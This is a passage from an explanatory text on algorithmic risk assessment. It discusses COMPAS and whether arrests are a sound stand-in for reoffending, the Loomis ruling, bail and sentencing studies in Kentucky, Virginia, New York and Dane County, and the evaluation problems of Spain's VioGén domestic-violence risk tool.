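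If 12% of the white defendants, or about 294 people, reoffended without being rearrested, reoffending would be equally common in both groups. Suppose COMPAS gave these people medium or high scores 52% of the time, as it did for white defendants who were rearrested. Then 154 of the 349 white "false positives" in the table would really be reoffenders. The white false positive rate would fall from 23% to 16% while the Black rate stayed at 45%, widening the gap that ProPublica reported. The share of flagged white defendants who reoffended would rise from 59% to 77%, compared with 63% for Black defendants, so the equality that Northpointe relied on would disappear.

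In this example there is no gap in crime, yet the error rates are further apart than before. This is evidence against reading the impossibility results as showing that the gap in error rates simply reflects a gap in crime. Fogliato and colleagues found that disparities grew under most, but not all, assumptions about which white defendants had hidden offences. The claim that scores mean the same thing in both groups was especially fragile. As few as 20 hidden reoffenders could overturn it in a standard statistical test if they all had a score of 8. That worst case is unlikely, but arrest data cannot rule it out.

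The same method can also clear a tool of apparent bias. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing records that seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If police had missed about 7% of the white offenders who committed new crimes, and those people had the right mix of scores, the apparent bias would vanish.

The best evidence that police catch Black offenders more often comes from drug crime. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) cite estimates that Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but only 12.5% of people who use illegal drugs. They conclude that COMPAS is a biased measure of reoffending, though not of rearrest. In the Broward data, they estimate that Black defendants were rearrested 12 to 19 percentage points more often than otherwise similar white defendants, and that a standard model trained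 on those data widened the racial gap by a further 11 points.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use this evidence to challenge the common argument that making a risk score fairer reduces public safety because courts would release more people who go on to commit crimes. That loss of safety is normally measured in rearrests. If arrests exaggerate Black defendants' offending, an adjustment that makes a score worse at predicting arrest could make it better at predicting crime. The reasoning is sound, but the 12-to-19-point gap cannot prove that arrests do exaggerate Black defendants' offending, because some of the gap could reflect differences in behaviour that the records don't capture. The researchers call their evidence a strong indication but not conclusive proof.

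For violent crime, the bias may be in the opposite direction. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 36% of robberies by white offenders and 19% of those by Black offenders. For aggravated assault, the figures were 62% and 44%. The differences for murder and rape were small.

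Much of this difference came from where people lived. In Memphis, 89% of the people identified as offenders in simple assaults were Black, and 26% of these assaults led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, 57% were Black and 54% of the assaults led to an arrest. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. The paper suggests that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. It covers only incidents that police knew about, and it relies on records of the offender's race that may be wrong.

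A developer therefore cannot fix the label with one correction for race. Arrests probably overstate Black people's share of drug crime and may understate their share of robbery, and COMPAS's general score combines both kinds of arrest in one number. The errors need not cancel out for any individual. The score could overstate the risk posed by a drug user in a heavily policed district and understate the risk posed by a robber in Memphis.

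Predicting only arrests for violent crimes would bring the label closer to what judges want to know. But such arrests are rare, so a model has less data to learn from. When COMPAS predicted violent recidivism in Broward, it was right only 20% of the time. The label would also still miss crimes that don't lead to an arrest, especially sexual violence, since police made an arrest in only about a quarter of the rapes in the 16-state data.

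Developers can at least avoid inputs that mainly predict where police look, as a person's neighbourhood did in some of the simulations by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. The researchers then used the real arrest records of 25,918 people, but they still had to invent the offences, and whether to include neighbourhood again depended on their assumptions about them.

### Strangers on the internet and a two-variable model

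COMPAS was also not very good at predicting rearrest. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared it with untrained people they recruited online. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which reuses their data, participants read short case files on Broward defendants and predicted whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years. In the version that left out the defendants' race, 400 people each judged 50 cases from a pool of 1,000.

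COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and the participants did about as well. Since 47% of the defendants in the pool were arrested again, someone who answered "no" every time would have been right 53% of the time. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple statistical model matched COMPAS using only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions.

Equivant objected that the study had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. If COMPAS uses only a few, it is less surprising that a model with two could match it, but this does little to justify buying COMPAS. Equivant also objected that the study had no independent sample. This objection is stronger, because a model fitted to Broward records and tested on other Broward records has an advantage over a program that compares people with a national group.

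Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). Under similar conditions, people again did about as well as algorithms. But Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right, and judges rarely get such quick feedback. People did clearly worse than the algorithms without this feedback, and they also fell behind when the case files contained more information. These results fit the older research that Chouldechova cites, in which statistical tools tend to predict better than professionals.

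A judge could work out the two-variable score by hand and a defendant could check it, which is an advantage over a secret formula of similar accuracy. But like COMPAS, the score would predict arrest rather than reoffending. A defendant with a long record from a heavily policed district would have no better way to show that the record overstated the danger they posed.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

Eric Loomis was one of the defendants who challenged a COMPAS score in court. Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to trying to flee from an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three risk scores. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. Loomis got six years in prison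 and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that using the score violated his constitutional right to due process. He could not test its accuracy because the formula was a trade secret. The score described people with similar histories, while he had a right to a sentence based on his own case. It also took his gender into account. There is a statistical case for considering gender, since ProPublica found that 61% of Broward men with high scores were arrested again, compared with 48% of women with high scores.

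The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in July 2016. Bradley, writing for the court, held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing as long as it is not the deciding factor. The trial judge had given other reasons and said the sentence would have been the same without the score. On secrecy, Bradley noted that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers attached to his report, including one that listed 12 previous arrests. This would have let him correct a wrong number, but not learn how much each arrest had added to his score.

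The court also agreed with a warning in Loomis's file that risk scores should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. It still let judges use the scores to help decide whether an offender could live safely in the community under supervision. For someone hoping for probation, that is almost the same as deciding whether they go to prison. Whether a judge has used COMPAS properly therefore depends largely on how the judge explains the sentence. Abrahamson wrote in a concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* that judges must put a meaningful account of their reasoning about the tool on the record.

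The ruling requires any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to carry four cautions:

1. The company has used trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
2. The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet checked it against Wisconsin's population.
3. Some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
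4. Officials must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.

These cautions are sensible, but none of them mentions that COMPAS was tested against arrests. A judge who reads all four could still believe that a high score estimates the chance of another crime. The second caution could prompt a Wisconsin study, which would presumably compare scores with arrests there. COMPAS could do well in that study even if police in Milwaukee and in a small town caught very different shares of offenders. The third raises the question of race but does not specify whether the problem lies in the cut-off, the prediction or the arrest records.

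Loomis had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and the court took accuracy to mean how well COMPAS predicts recidivism. It did not ask what the developer had counted as recidivism. The court could have added a fifth caution, that the general score estimates the chance of a new arrest, including for a misdemeanour, and that this chance depends partly on the police.

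## Kentucky and Virginia: risk scores in the hands of judges

Wisconsin's highest court let judges use COMPAS on condition that they made the decisions themselves. Most American courts that use risk scores work this way, so what happens to defendants depends partly on what judges want. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared Kentucky and Virginia, which both gave scores to judges, and concluded that the effects "depend crucially on how judges use them". If a judge ignores a score, it does neither good nor harm. Establishing whether a court is pursuing the wrong objective therefore requires examining the judge's aims and any recommendation that officials attach to the score, as well as the formula.

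### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the score. The law also recommended that they not require money bail, the sum a defendant must pay to leave jail, from anyone at low or moderate risk.

In 2018, the law professor Megan Stevenson published a study comparing bail decisions in more than a million criminal cases before and after the law took effect. According to The Intercept (2020), she found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

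The share of defendants who got out of jail rose much less, presumably because many of them would have paid bail anyway. Missed court dates and arrests of people awaiting trial both increased. Releasing more people gives more of them the chance to miss court, so the increases don't show that the scores were wrong. But supporters had hoped that better predictions would let judges release more people without such increases, and Stevenson found no sign of this. One weakness of her comparison is that the law also changed other parts of criminal justice, including whom the police arrested.

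### A recommendation as cover

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same law to separate predictions from recommendations, which courts usually introduce together. A prediction estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or face a new arrest. A recommendation is advice on what the judge should do about that risk, so it includes a view of how much risk is acceptable. In June 2011, Kentucky kept the same formula, whose results judges could already see, and added a recommendation for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off but not for those just above it.

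Albright measured how the difference between these two groups changed when the law took effect. Near the cut-off, decisions to set no money bail rose by around 40%. Part of that rise might have come from judges looking at the scores for the first time. Albright therefore estimated that judges had used the scores in about 80% of cases before the law, and attributed a 30–40% increase to the recommendation alone.

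The recommendation affected judges' decisions even when the score gave them no new information. Some defendants faced only minor charges and had no previous convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors, so any judge could see that they were low-risk. Lenient bail decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright attributes the results to judges' worry about blame. If a defendant commits a serious crime after release, a judge who followed the recommendation can share responsibility with the people who wrote it. This fits the results, but so does a simpler explanation, that judges were doing what the legislature had asked. Either way, Kentucky's judges had been setting money bail for people they could already see were low-risk, so a more accurate score would not have helped those people.

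According to slides on the study by Albright, judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Stevenson found no effect on the racial gap in detention after allowing for different trends across the state. Both findings can be true because a judge can depart from a lenient recommendation by setting bail, and the defendant can avoid detention by paying it.

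Albright's finding could reflect racial bias, but it could also reflect something in the cases that the score omitted, such as the details of the alleged offence. The score is also not a reliable way to compare the two groups, because any racial bias in arrests affects it.

### Why Virginia's judges spared the young

Virginia gives judges a risk score at sentencing. The state introduced the score statewide in 2002 for nonviolent felonies such as theft and drug offences. Legislators wanted to keep the lowest-risk offenders out of prison, about a quarter of those who would otherwise have gone.

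In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that Virginia judges changed their sentencing in response to risk scores, but found no detectable reduction in incarceration or improvement in public safety. In a 2019 version, they reported that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, with no robust fall in reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. Virginia had explicitly told judges that the scores were supposed to reduce the prison population, according to *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021), which summarises a lecture by Stevenson.

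Age is part of the explanation. Young adults commit more crime than older ones, so youth adds a lot to a risk score. But Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were systematically lenient to young defendants despite their high risk, consistent with a long tradition of giving lighter sentences to the young.

Suppose a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same theft and have the same criminal record. Because of their ages, the score puts their chances of reoffending at 50% and 20%. A judge who cares only about preventing crime would send the 19-year-old to prison and give the 45-year-old probation. A judge who asks how much punishment each deserves might do the opposite, because 19-year-olds tend to be more impulsive and more easily led. Preventing crime and giving deserved punishment are both ordinary purposes of a sentence, but the score covers only the first.

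This limits what even a very accurate score can achieve. If judges will not hold youth against a defendant, they in effect disregard one of the score's most informative inputs. It also complicates research on judges. An economist who sees judges sparing high-risk teenagers might conclude that they predict crime badly, when they may know the risk and have decided to accept it. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier studies may have overestimated judges' errors for this reason.

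Leniency towards young defendants would by itself have reduced the prison population, but the population did not fall. Longer sentences for other people with high scores must have offset some of the reduction. Virginia's judges also did not all share one aim. *Judging Risk*, a California Law Review article that combined sentencing data with a survey of judges, found that their use of the scores varied widely and that they disagreed about whether to use them at all. A defendant's sentence could therefore depend on which judge heard the case.

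### Ten defendants, four of them in jail

The case for giving algorithms more power is that judges make many bad predictions, but this is hard to prove because of selective labels. For example, a judge might detain four of ten defendants until trial, while an algorithm would detain a different four.

| Defendants | Judge's decision | Outcome | Algorithm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Release | Both missed court | Detain |
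| C, D, E and F | Release | All came to court | Release |
| G and H | Detain | Unknown | Release |
| I and J | Detain | Unknown | Detain |

Two of the people the judge released missed court. The algorithm would have detained both of them and released G and H instead. Because the judge detained G and H, nobody knows whether they would have come to court. If both had come, the algorithm would have cut the number of missed dates from two to zero. If both had stayed away, the number would still have been two, and only the people in jail would have been different.

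One way to fill the gap is to compare G and H with released defendants who had similar charges and records. If C and D fit that description and came to court, perhaps G and H would have too. But the judge may have detained G and H for a reason that isn't in the database, such as an admission in court that they planned to leave the state. In that case, the comparison makes the algorithm look better than it is.

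A second, more lenient judge can help if the court assigns cases more or less at random. Suppose this judge releases eight of ten similar defendants, and three of the eight miss court. The algorithm then picks two of the eight to detain, which brings the number in jail to four, the same as under the first judge. If it picks two of the three who missed court, only one missed date remains, compared with two under the first judge. This comparison needs no guesswork because all eight outcomes are known. However, it can test only what happens when the algorithm detains more people than the lenient judge did, not whether the algorithm could safely release the two people that judge jailed.

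### The New York study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied both approaches to several hundred thousand New York City cases. New York is a convenient place to test predictions because its judges are supposed to decide release solely by predicting whether the defendant will return to court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*).

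For New York, the study uses "crime" to mean missed court dates. It predicted that an algorithm could have cut these by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. Judges had released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released then failed to appear.

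These headline figures depend on the assumption that detained people would have behaved like released people with similar records. Kleinberg and colleagues checked that assumption with the lenient-judge method, and the algorithm still did better than the stricter judges.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate the judges instead of predicting defendants' behaviour. It did better than the judges because it reproduced their general habits without the variation from case to case. They concluded that judges respond to "noise" as if it were useful information. A defendant's manner in the courtroom might be one example. What judges noticed beyond the information in the database seems to have misled them more often than it helped.

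Kleinberg and colleagues also warned that a judge may care about things the algorithm does not predict. A judge might accept more missed court dates to prevent one violent crime, or to avoid jailing a larger share of Black defendants. If an algorithm ignored those aims, its decisions could lead to fewer missed dates than the judge's and still be worse overall. They tested for this and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities.

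That answers the objection for aims recorded in the data, but not for a judge who releases a mother because her children would otherwise go into care. I still expect missing aims to matter less in New York than in Virginia. Blame is central to sentencing, but it is not supposed to affect decisions about defendants awaiting trial, because they have not been convicted.

The New York gains also come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides alone, whereas Kentucky and Virginia gave risk scores to judges, who could disregard them.

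### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, directly tested the combination of judge and score. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. Local rules then turn the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying.

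*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the trial's design. Court staff numbered cases in order of arrival and used the case number to choose the half in which the official at the first hearing would receive the PSA. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

Random assignment avoids much of the selective-labels problem. Suppose 200 defendants are randomly split into two equal groups. Without the score, officials give signature bonds to 75 of the first 100, of whom 18 commit new crimes and 57 do not. With the score, they give signature bonds to 70 of the second 100, of whom 15 commit new crimes and 55 do not. The score has prevented three releases that led to new crimes. Because the split was random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would commit no new crime if released. Two fewer of them got signature bonds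 in the second group, so two more must have faced bail unnecessarily, although nobody knows which two. The score has therefore reduced the total number of mistakes by one per 100 defendants.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applied this reasoning to 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. The score did not significantly change the number of mistakes. Officials often disagreed with it, usually in the lenient direction. According to an earlier version of the paper, officials who did not see the PSA gave signature bonds in 195 of the 344 cases (57%) where it would have recommended cash bail. When officials did see it, they still gave signature bonds in 48% of such cases.

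If officials had followed the PSA every time, they would have imposed more unnecessary bail. For anyone who considers unnecessary bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime, the officials' own decisions were better. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the officials when the researchers gave it the same information, though much stronger models have appeared since.

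The final results came in January 2024. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the score had modestly changed decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% got signature bonds when officials saw the score, compared with 58% when they did not. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group committed new crimes, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial also found no significant effect on missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

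Danser and colleagues offer two explanations but are sure of neither. The first is that the scores predicted poorly, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. The second is that bail rarely changed what defendants did. The researchers estimated that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not if they had to pay bail. The other 95% would act the same way whatever the official decided.

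If the second explanation is right, the PSA had the wrong objective for the decision it was supposed to improve. Even a perfect forecast of who would misbehave would have given officials a reason to choose bail in only about one case in twenty. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue that a court needs to know how each defendant would respond to each possible decision. Bail would prevent some defendants from committing a crime and lead others to commit one. A third group would offend with or without bail, and a fourth would not offend in either case. An ordinary risk score gives the same high number to a defendant whom bail would stop as to one who would offend regardless. They set out how to evaluate decisions using these responses, but have not built a score based on them for courts to use.

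Before the results were available, Dane County announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), that officials would receive the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020.

### When overriding the score was right

Virginia judges' leniency towards young defendants is the best example of correcting a narrow objective. It was systematic and followed a recognised principle of sentencing that the score could not take into account. Someone who thinks prison should serve only to prevent crime will disagree, but better data would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about the purpose of a sentence.

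The evidence of human error is also strong. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports economist Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour. His method tests for patterns of decisions that accurate predictions could not explain, even if judges differ in how much risk they will accept. It requires an assumption about which characteristics judges might care about for reasons other than risk. For instance, if judges were lenient with some defendants out of mercy for their age, an analyst who assumed that age mattered only as a sign of risk would count those decisions as mistakes.

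Some overrides fit neither description. Kentucky's judges had little to gain in accuracy from setting money bail for people with no risk factors, but they may have been protecting themselves from criticism. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found a similar motive behind harsh decisions. The judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive conditions that eased the pressures of heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. When a judge cites a score only to support a decision already made, improving the score's accuracy would mostly make the excuse more convincing.

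Judges in four Utah counties overrode the PSA toward harsher decisions, the opposite of what officials did in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai and colleagues report a trial in the Utah counties in which judges who saw the PSA imposed cash bail in 72% of the cases where it recommended release without bail, compared with about 80% of such cases for judges who did not see it. Each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning scores into recommendations, which may explain part of the difference from Wisconsin.

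Utah's judges made these decisions from paperwork, without seeing the defendant or hearing from a lawyer, so they could not have relied on anything they noticed in court. The researchers obtained the same files. Either the judges had a different goal from the one the recommendation was designed to serve, or they misjudged the risk.

The rearrest figures do not show which. Among people whom the PSA would have recommended for release, and whose judges did not see it, 14.0% of those given cash bail had a new arrest within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released without it. The judges may have spotted some risk that the PSA missed. But bail can also cause new arrests, for example if someone loses a job after a few weeks in jail, and 86% of the people given bail had no new arrest in those two years. Courts could learn more by asking judges to write down their reason for each override when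 they make it. Researchers could then separate judgements about what a defendant deserves, such as "he is only 19", from predictions such as "he will not come back", which they can check, at least for the people judges release.

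## VioGén: predicting repeat domestic violence in Spain

Spanish police use VioGén to assess the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. If it rates a woman's risk too low, she may go home without protection from a man who intends to kill her. VioGén can therefore do harm by keeping police away, whereas PredPol's maps and Pasco County's list did harm mainly by sending police to people. Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007. By January 2025 it had covered more than 831,500 women, according to the ministry's current protocol for police, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

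### From a complaint to a level of protection

When a woman reports violence, an officer interviews her and tries to check her account with witnesses, documents and the accused man. The officer then fills in a form. The version introduced in 2019 has 35 indicators, such as whether the man used a weapon, threatened suicide or showed extreme jealousy. VioGén adds up the weights of the indicators that are present and compares the total with fixed cut-offs to assign a risk level. The officer can raise that level but not lower it, and must finish the assessment before the woman leaves the station.

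The table shows the main police measures at each level under the 2025 protocol. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it. The case numbers come from the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025) and cover active cases on 31 October 2025.

| Level | Active cases | Main police measures | Next assessment within |
|---|---|---|---|
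| Low | 89,006 (85%) | Emergency numbers, safety advice, calls or visits | 60 days with a court order, 90 without |
| Medium | 14,753 (14%) | Occasional checks at her home and workplace | 30 days |
| High | 988 (0.9%) | Frequent checks on the man's movements, request for an electronic tag | 7 days |
| Extreme | 23 (0.02%) | Permanent guard for her, intensive monitoring of him | 72 hours |

Officers also send the result to the judge and prosecutor, so a low rating could influence whether a court grants a restraining order.

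### Predicting any violence to prevent the worst

VioGén is meant to prevent further violence, above all serious injury and death. Martínez, García and colleagues explain that the version in use until 2024 estimated a broader proxy, the risk of any new act of violence regardless of severity, including psychological abuse and breaches of court orders. A perfect forecast of that outcome would rank a woman who is certain to receive abusive messages above one with a 10% chance of being killed by her partner.

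The proxy also depends on women going back to the police. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, cites a survey in which only 21.7% of women who had suffered violence from a partner had reported it. One lawyer told Eticas that victims feel disbelieved when they get a low rating. If some of these women do not report the next assault, their low ratings will look correct in the records.

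Killings more closely match what the police most want to prevent, but they are too rare to train a model on directly. The Ministerio de Igualdad's *Principales datos Diciembre 2025* counts 48 women killed by partners or former partners in 2025. Eticas found that about 27% of such victims between 2009 and 2019 had previously gone to the police. If that share still held, about 13 of the 48 had done so. VioGén had over 100,000 active cases that year, so a model that predicted no killings at all would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

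In 2019 the developers therefore added a second calculation, the H-scale, to detect signs of lethal danger. It uses 13 of the indicators, with suicide threats by the man among the strongest. When it finds a dangerous combination, VioGén alerts the judge and prosecutor and recommends a further expert assessment.

### What the developers' studies found

The developers built and tested an earlier version of the form by following 3,907 women who entered the system in late 2015 and checking for repeat violence until the end of April 2016. They used 60% of the cases to choose the weights and the rest to check them. The test was sound, but the follow-up lasted only five to seven months and could count only violence that the police learned about.

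The H-scale's developers reported that it detected 84% of killings and correctly cleared 60% of other cases. Given one killing and one other case, it scored the killing higher about 80% of the time. They also reported that 19% of its alerts were correct, but that figure depends on the share of killings in the study, which must have been about a tenth given these error rates.

Real killings are far rarer. Eticas notes that Spain had 70,723 reports of partner violence and 21 killings in the first half of 2021. Even if all 21 victims had gone to the police, an H-scale with the same error rates would flag about 28,300 reports to find 18 of the victims, or about one killing for every 1,600 alerts. VioGén limits alerts by issuing them only for women at medium risk or above. The scale could still help to choose who gets a closer look, but very few of the women it flags would be killed even without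 protection.

Eticas objects that most studies of VioGén come from its developers or from people with ties to the ministry and police. As with PredPol's trials, this makes independent checks more important, though it does not mean the results are wrong.

### An audit without the scores

Eticas offered to do an internal audit of VioGén for free, but the ministry never took up the offer. Eticas instead used public court records and interviewed 31 women who had been through the system. About 80% of them described problems with the questionnaire, and 35% did not know their risk level. One migrant woman said police in one city had refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. Police in another city accepted it, and VioGén rated her risk as high. The women came from a survivors' network, so their experiences may not be typical, but the migrant woman's case shows how much can depend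 on whether an officer fills in the form.

The court records covered 126 women who had reported violence and were later killed. Eticas counted the 71 without a protection order as VioGén's false negatives. But judges grant protection orders, and the records did not include VioGén's ratings. Eticas's count may therefore include women whom VioGén rated as high risk and omit women it rated as low risk.

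The same problem affects Eticas's finding that VioGén gave lower scores to women without children. Of the 21 victims without children, 6 had protection orders, compared with 48 of the 100 with children. The difference could be due to chance or to the judges' decisions. ABC News nevertheless reported that the 71 women had received medium, low or negligible risk scores. It also quoted Eticas's founder, Gemma Galdon Clavell, as saying that the engineers never had data on what happened to women after they were scored, but the developers' follow-up of 3,907 women contradicts this.

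The audit's best-known figure is that officers left 95% of ratings unchanged. Eticas took it from a 2014 study, so it describes an older version of the form. The figure may reflect automation bias, and Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied on the ratings more when they were busier. But officers could not lower a rating they thought was too high, so the figure does not show that they agreed with 95% of ratings. If most ratings were right, officers also had little reason to change them. A better test would be to check how often the files of women who were attacked again after a low rating contained a warning that the officer could have acted on.

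### Deaths after a low rating

In 2022, Lobna Hemid reported her husband to the police in Madrid. VioGén rated her risk as low, and she went home with no further protection. Her husband was released after a night in custody and stabbed her to death seven weeks later. Her case opens The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation by Satariano and Toll Pifarré.

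According to the AI Incident Database's summary of the investigation, 247 women had been killed since 2007 after VioGén assessed them. Of 98 killings that the reporters' figures cover in more detail, 55 followed a negligible or low rating. This is weaker evidence against VioGén than it seems, because negligible and low ratings made up between 87% and 94% of active cases from 2015 to 2021.

Suppose police assess 100,000 women and rate the risk as negligible or low for 90,000 of them and higher for the other 10,000. If 98 of the women are killed, 55 from the first group and 43 from the second, the death rates are about 6 and 43 per 10,000. Women with higher ratings would be killed about seven times as often, so the ratings would contain useful information even though most of the victims had negligible or low ratings.

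This calculation is rough because active cases include women whose ratings fell after months without an incident. The share of low ratings may have been smaller when women first reported. A proper comparison would take everyone who received each rating, follow them for the same length of time, and count how many suffered serious violence. Evaluators could then check whether a simpler rule or an experienced officer would have identified more of the victims while protecting the same number of women.

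The same caution applies to the Madrid regional government's request for an urgent review of VioGén in October 2026. *Madrid pide revisar VioGén tras cuatro crímenes machistas* (Herrera Nieto, 2026) reports that four of the eight women killed in the region had low ratings. A year earlier, 89% of Madrid's active cases were rated low-risk, so if all eight women had ratings and the ratings were meaningless, we would expect about seven low ratings rather than four. But the other four women may never have reported anything, in which case every victim with a rating had a low one. *Quién carga con la prueba* (AIthropology Lab, 2026) reports that 34 of the 47 women killed nationally by partners or former partners in 2026 had no previous complaint on record, so no change to VioGén's formula would have helped them.

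### How many women the police can protect

Madrid also complained that VioGén rates only 1% of active cases as high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). That share depends on where the developers set the thresholds as well as on how much danger the women face. The developers wanted few women in real danger to fall below the lowest threshold, and most of the serious cases to be rated medium risk or above. They also wanted the number of women at each level to fit the resources available to protect them.

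A woman's VioGén risk level partly reflects how many officers the ministry expected to have. Eticas slightly overstated this when it concluded that VioGén gives only as many extreme ratings as the police can afford, because the cut-offs are fixed and do not change with each year's budget. Moving 5% of low-risk cases up to medium would give about 4,450 more women regular checks, and the police would need more staff or have to do less for someone else.

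As with Chicago's list, the accuracy a rating needs depends on how the police and courts use it. Martínez and colleagues argue that the same VioGén rating can justify more police protection without justifying pretrial detention.

A correct rating may also lead to the wrong protection. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who wanted to change the locks on her home. Three weeks later her former partner allegedly used his key to get in, and she died in a fire. Occasional patrols were unlikely to stop someone with a key. Restraining orders can fail too. *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026) reports that eight victims had one when they were killed.

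### When protection makes a good forecast look wrong

Effective police protection makes VioGén harder to evaluate. Suppose 100 women with high ratings each have a 50% chance of another assault without protection, and police cut that chance to 10%. Another 1,000 women have low ratings, little protection and a 10% chance of another assault. After a year, there would be 10 assaults in the first group and 100 in the second, the same rate in both. An evaluator might call the ratings useless and count 90 women in the first group as false positives, although police had prevented 40 assaults.

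If the developers then used those records to choose new weights, they might conclude that threats with a weapon no longer predict violence. The next version would give women facing such threats lower risk ratings, the police would protect them less, and more of them would be assaulted. VioGén does not update itself, so this cannot happen automatically. But developers who revise the form still have to rely on data about women whom the police were already protecting.

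When a court detains a defendant instead of granting bail, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released. VioGén's records do include outcomes, but police protection may have changed them. To measure that effect, researchers would need to know what protection each woman actually received, not just what her risk level required. They could then compare women just above a cut-off with women just below it, who should face similar danger but receive different protection.

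The 2025 protocol could allow another comparison, because it requires officers to record in VioGén when they cannot provide all the protection a woman's risk level requires. Researchers could compare these women with others at the same level who got full protection, though overstretched police stations may differ in other ways. Satariano and Toll Pifarré say VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall. That may well be true, but it is hard to test. Researchers cited by Eticas point out that police cannot ethically leave a control group unprotected, and that laws and policing have also changed over the years.

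### What changed in 2025

Spain introduced the VioGén-2 platform in October 2024, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). A new protocol for using it took effect on 30 June 2025. The protocol abolished the lowest rating, which meant that police saw no appreciable risk, because some women given that rating later suffered serious attacks. "Low" is now the lowest level, and the protocol describes it as roughly the risk of an average woman among a specific group of victims. A woman might not understand this comparison if an officer tells her only that her risk is low.

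The change removed a misleading label, but it did not by itself move many women into the levels with regular checks. In 2021, 87% of active cases were rated negligible or low, and in October 2025, 85% were rated low. The protocol also introduced a period of extra supervision before police close some complex cases, and combined existing rules for men with several victims. According to the protocol, VioGén-2 uses no machine learning.

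No one seems to have published an evaluation of whether VioGén-2 predicts or prevents violence better than its predecessor. *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026) quotes a prosecutor who specialises in violence against women calling VioGén-2 a "good" tool, but that is only an opinion. *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Spain's transparency council gave the ministry ten days to disclose the technical incidents recorded in both versions.

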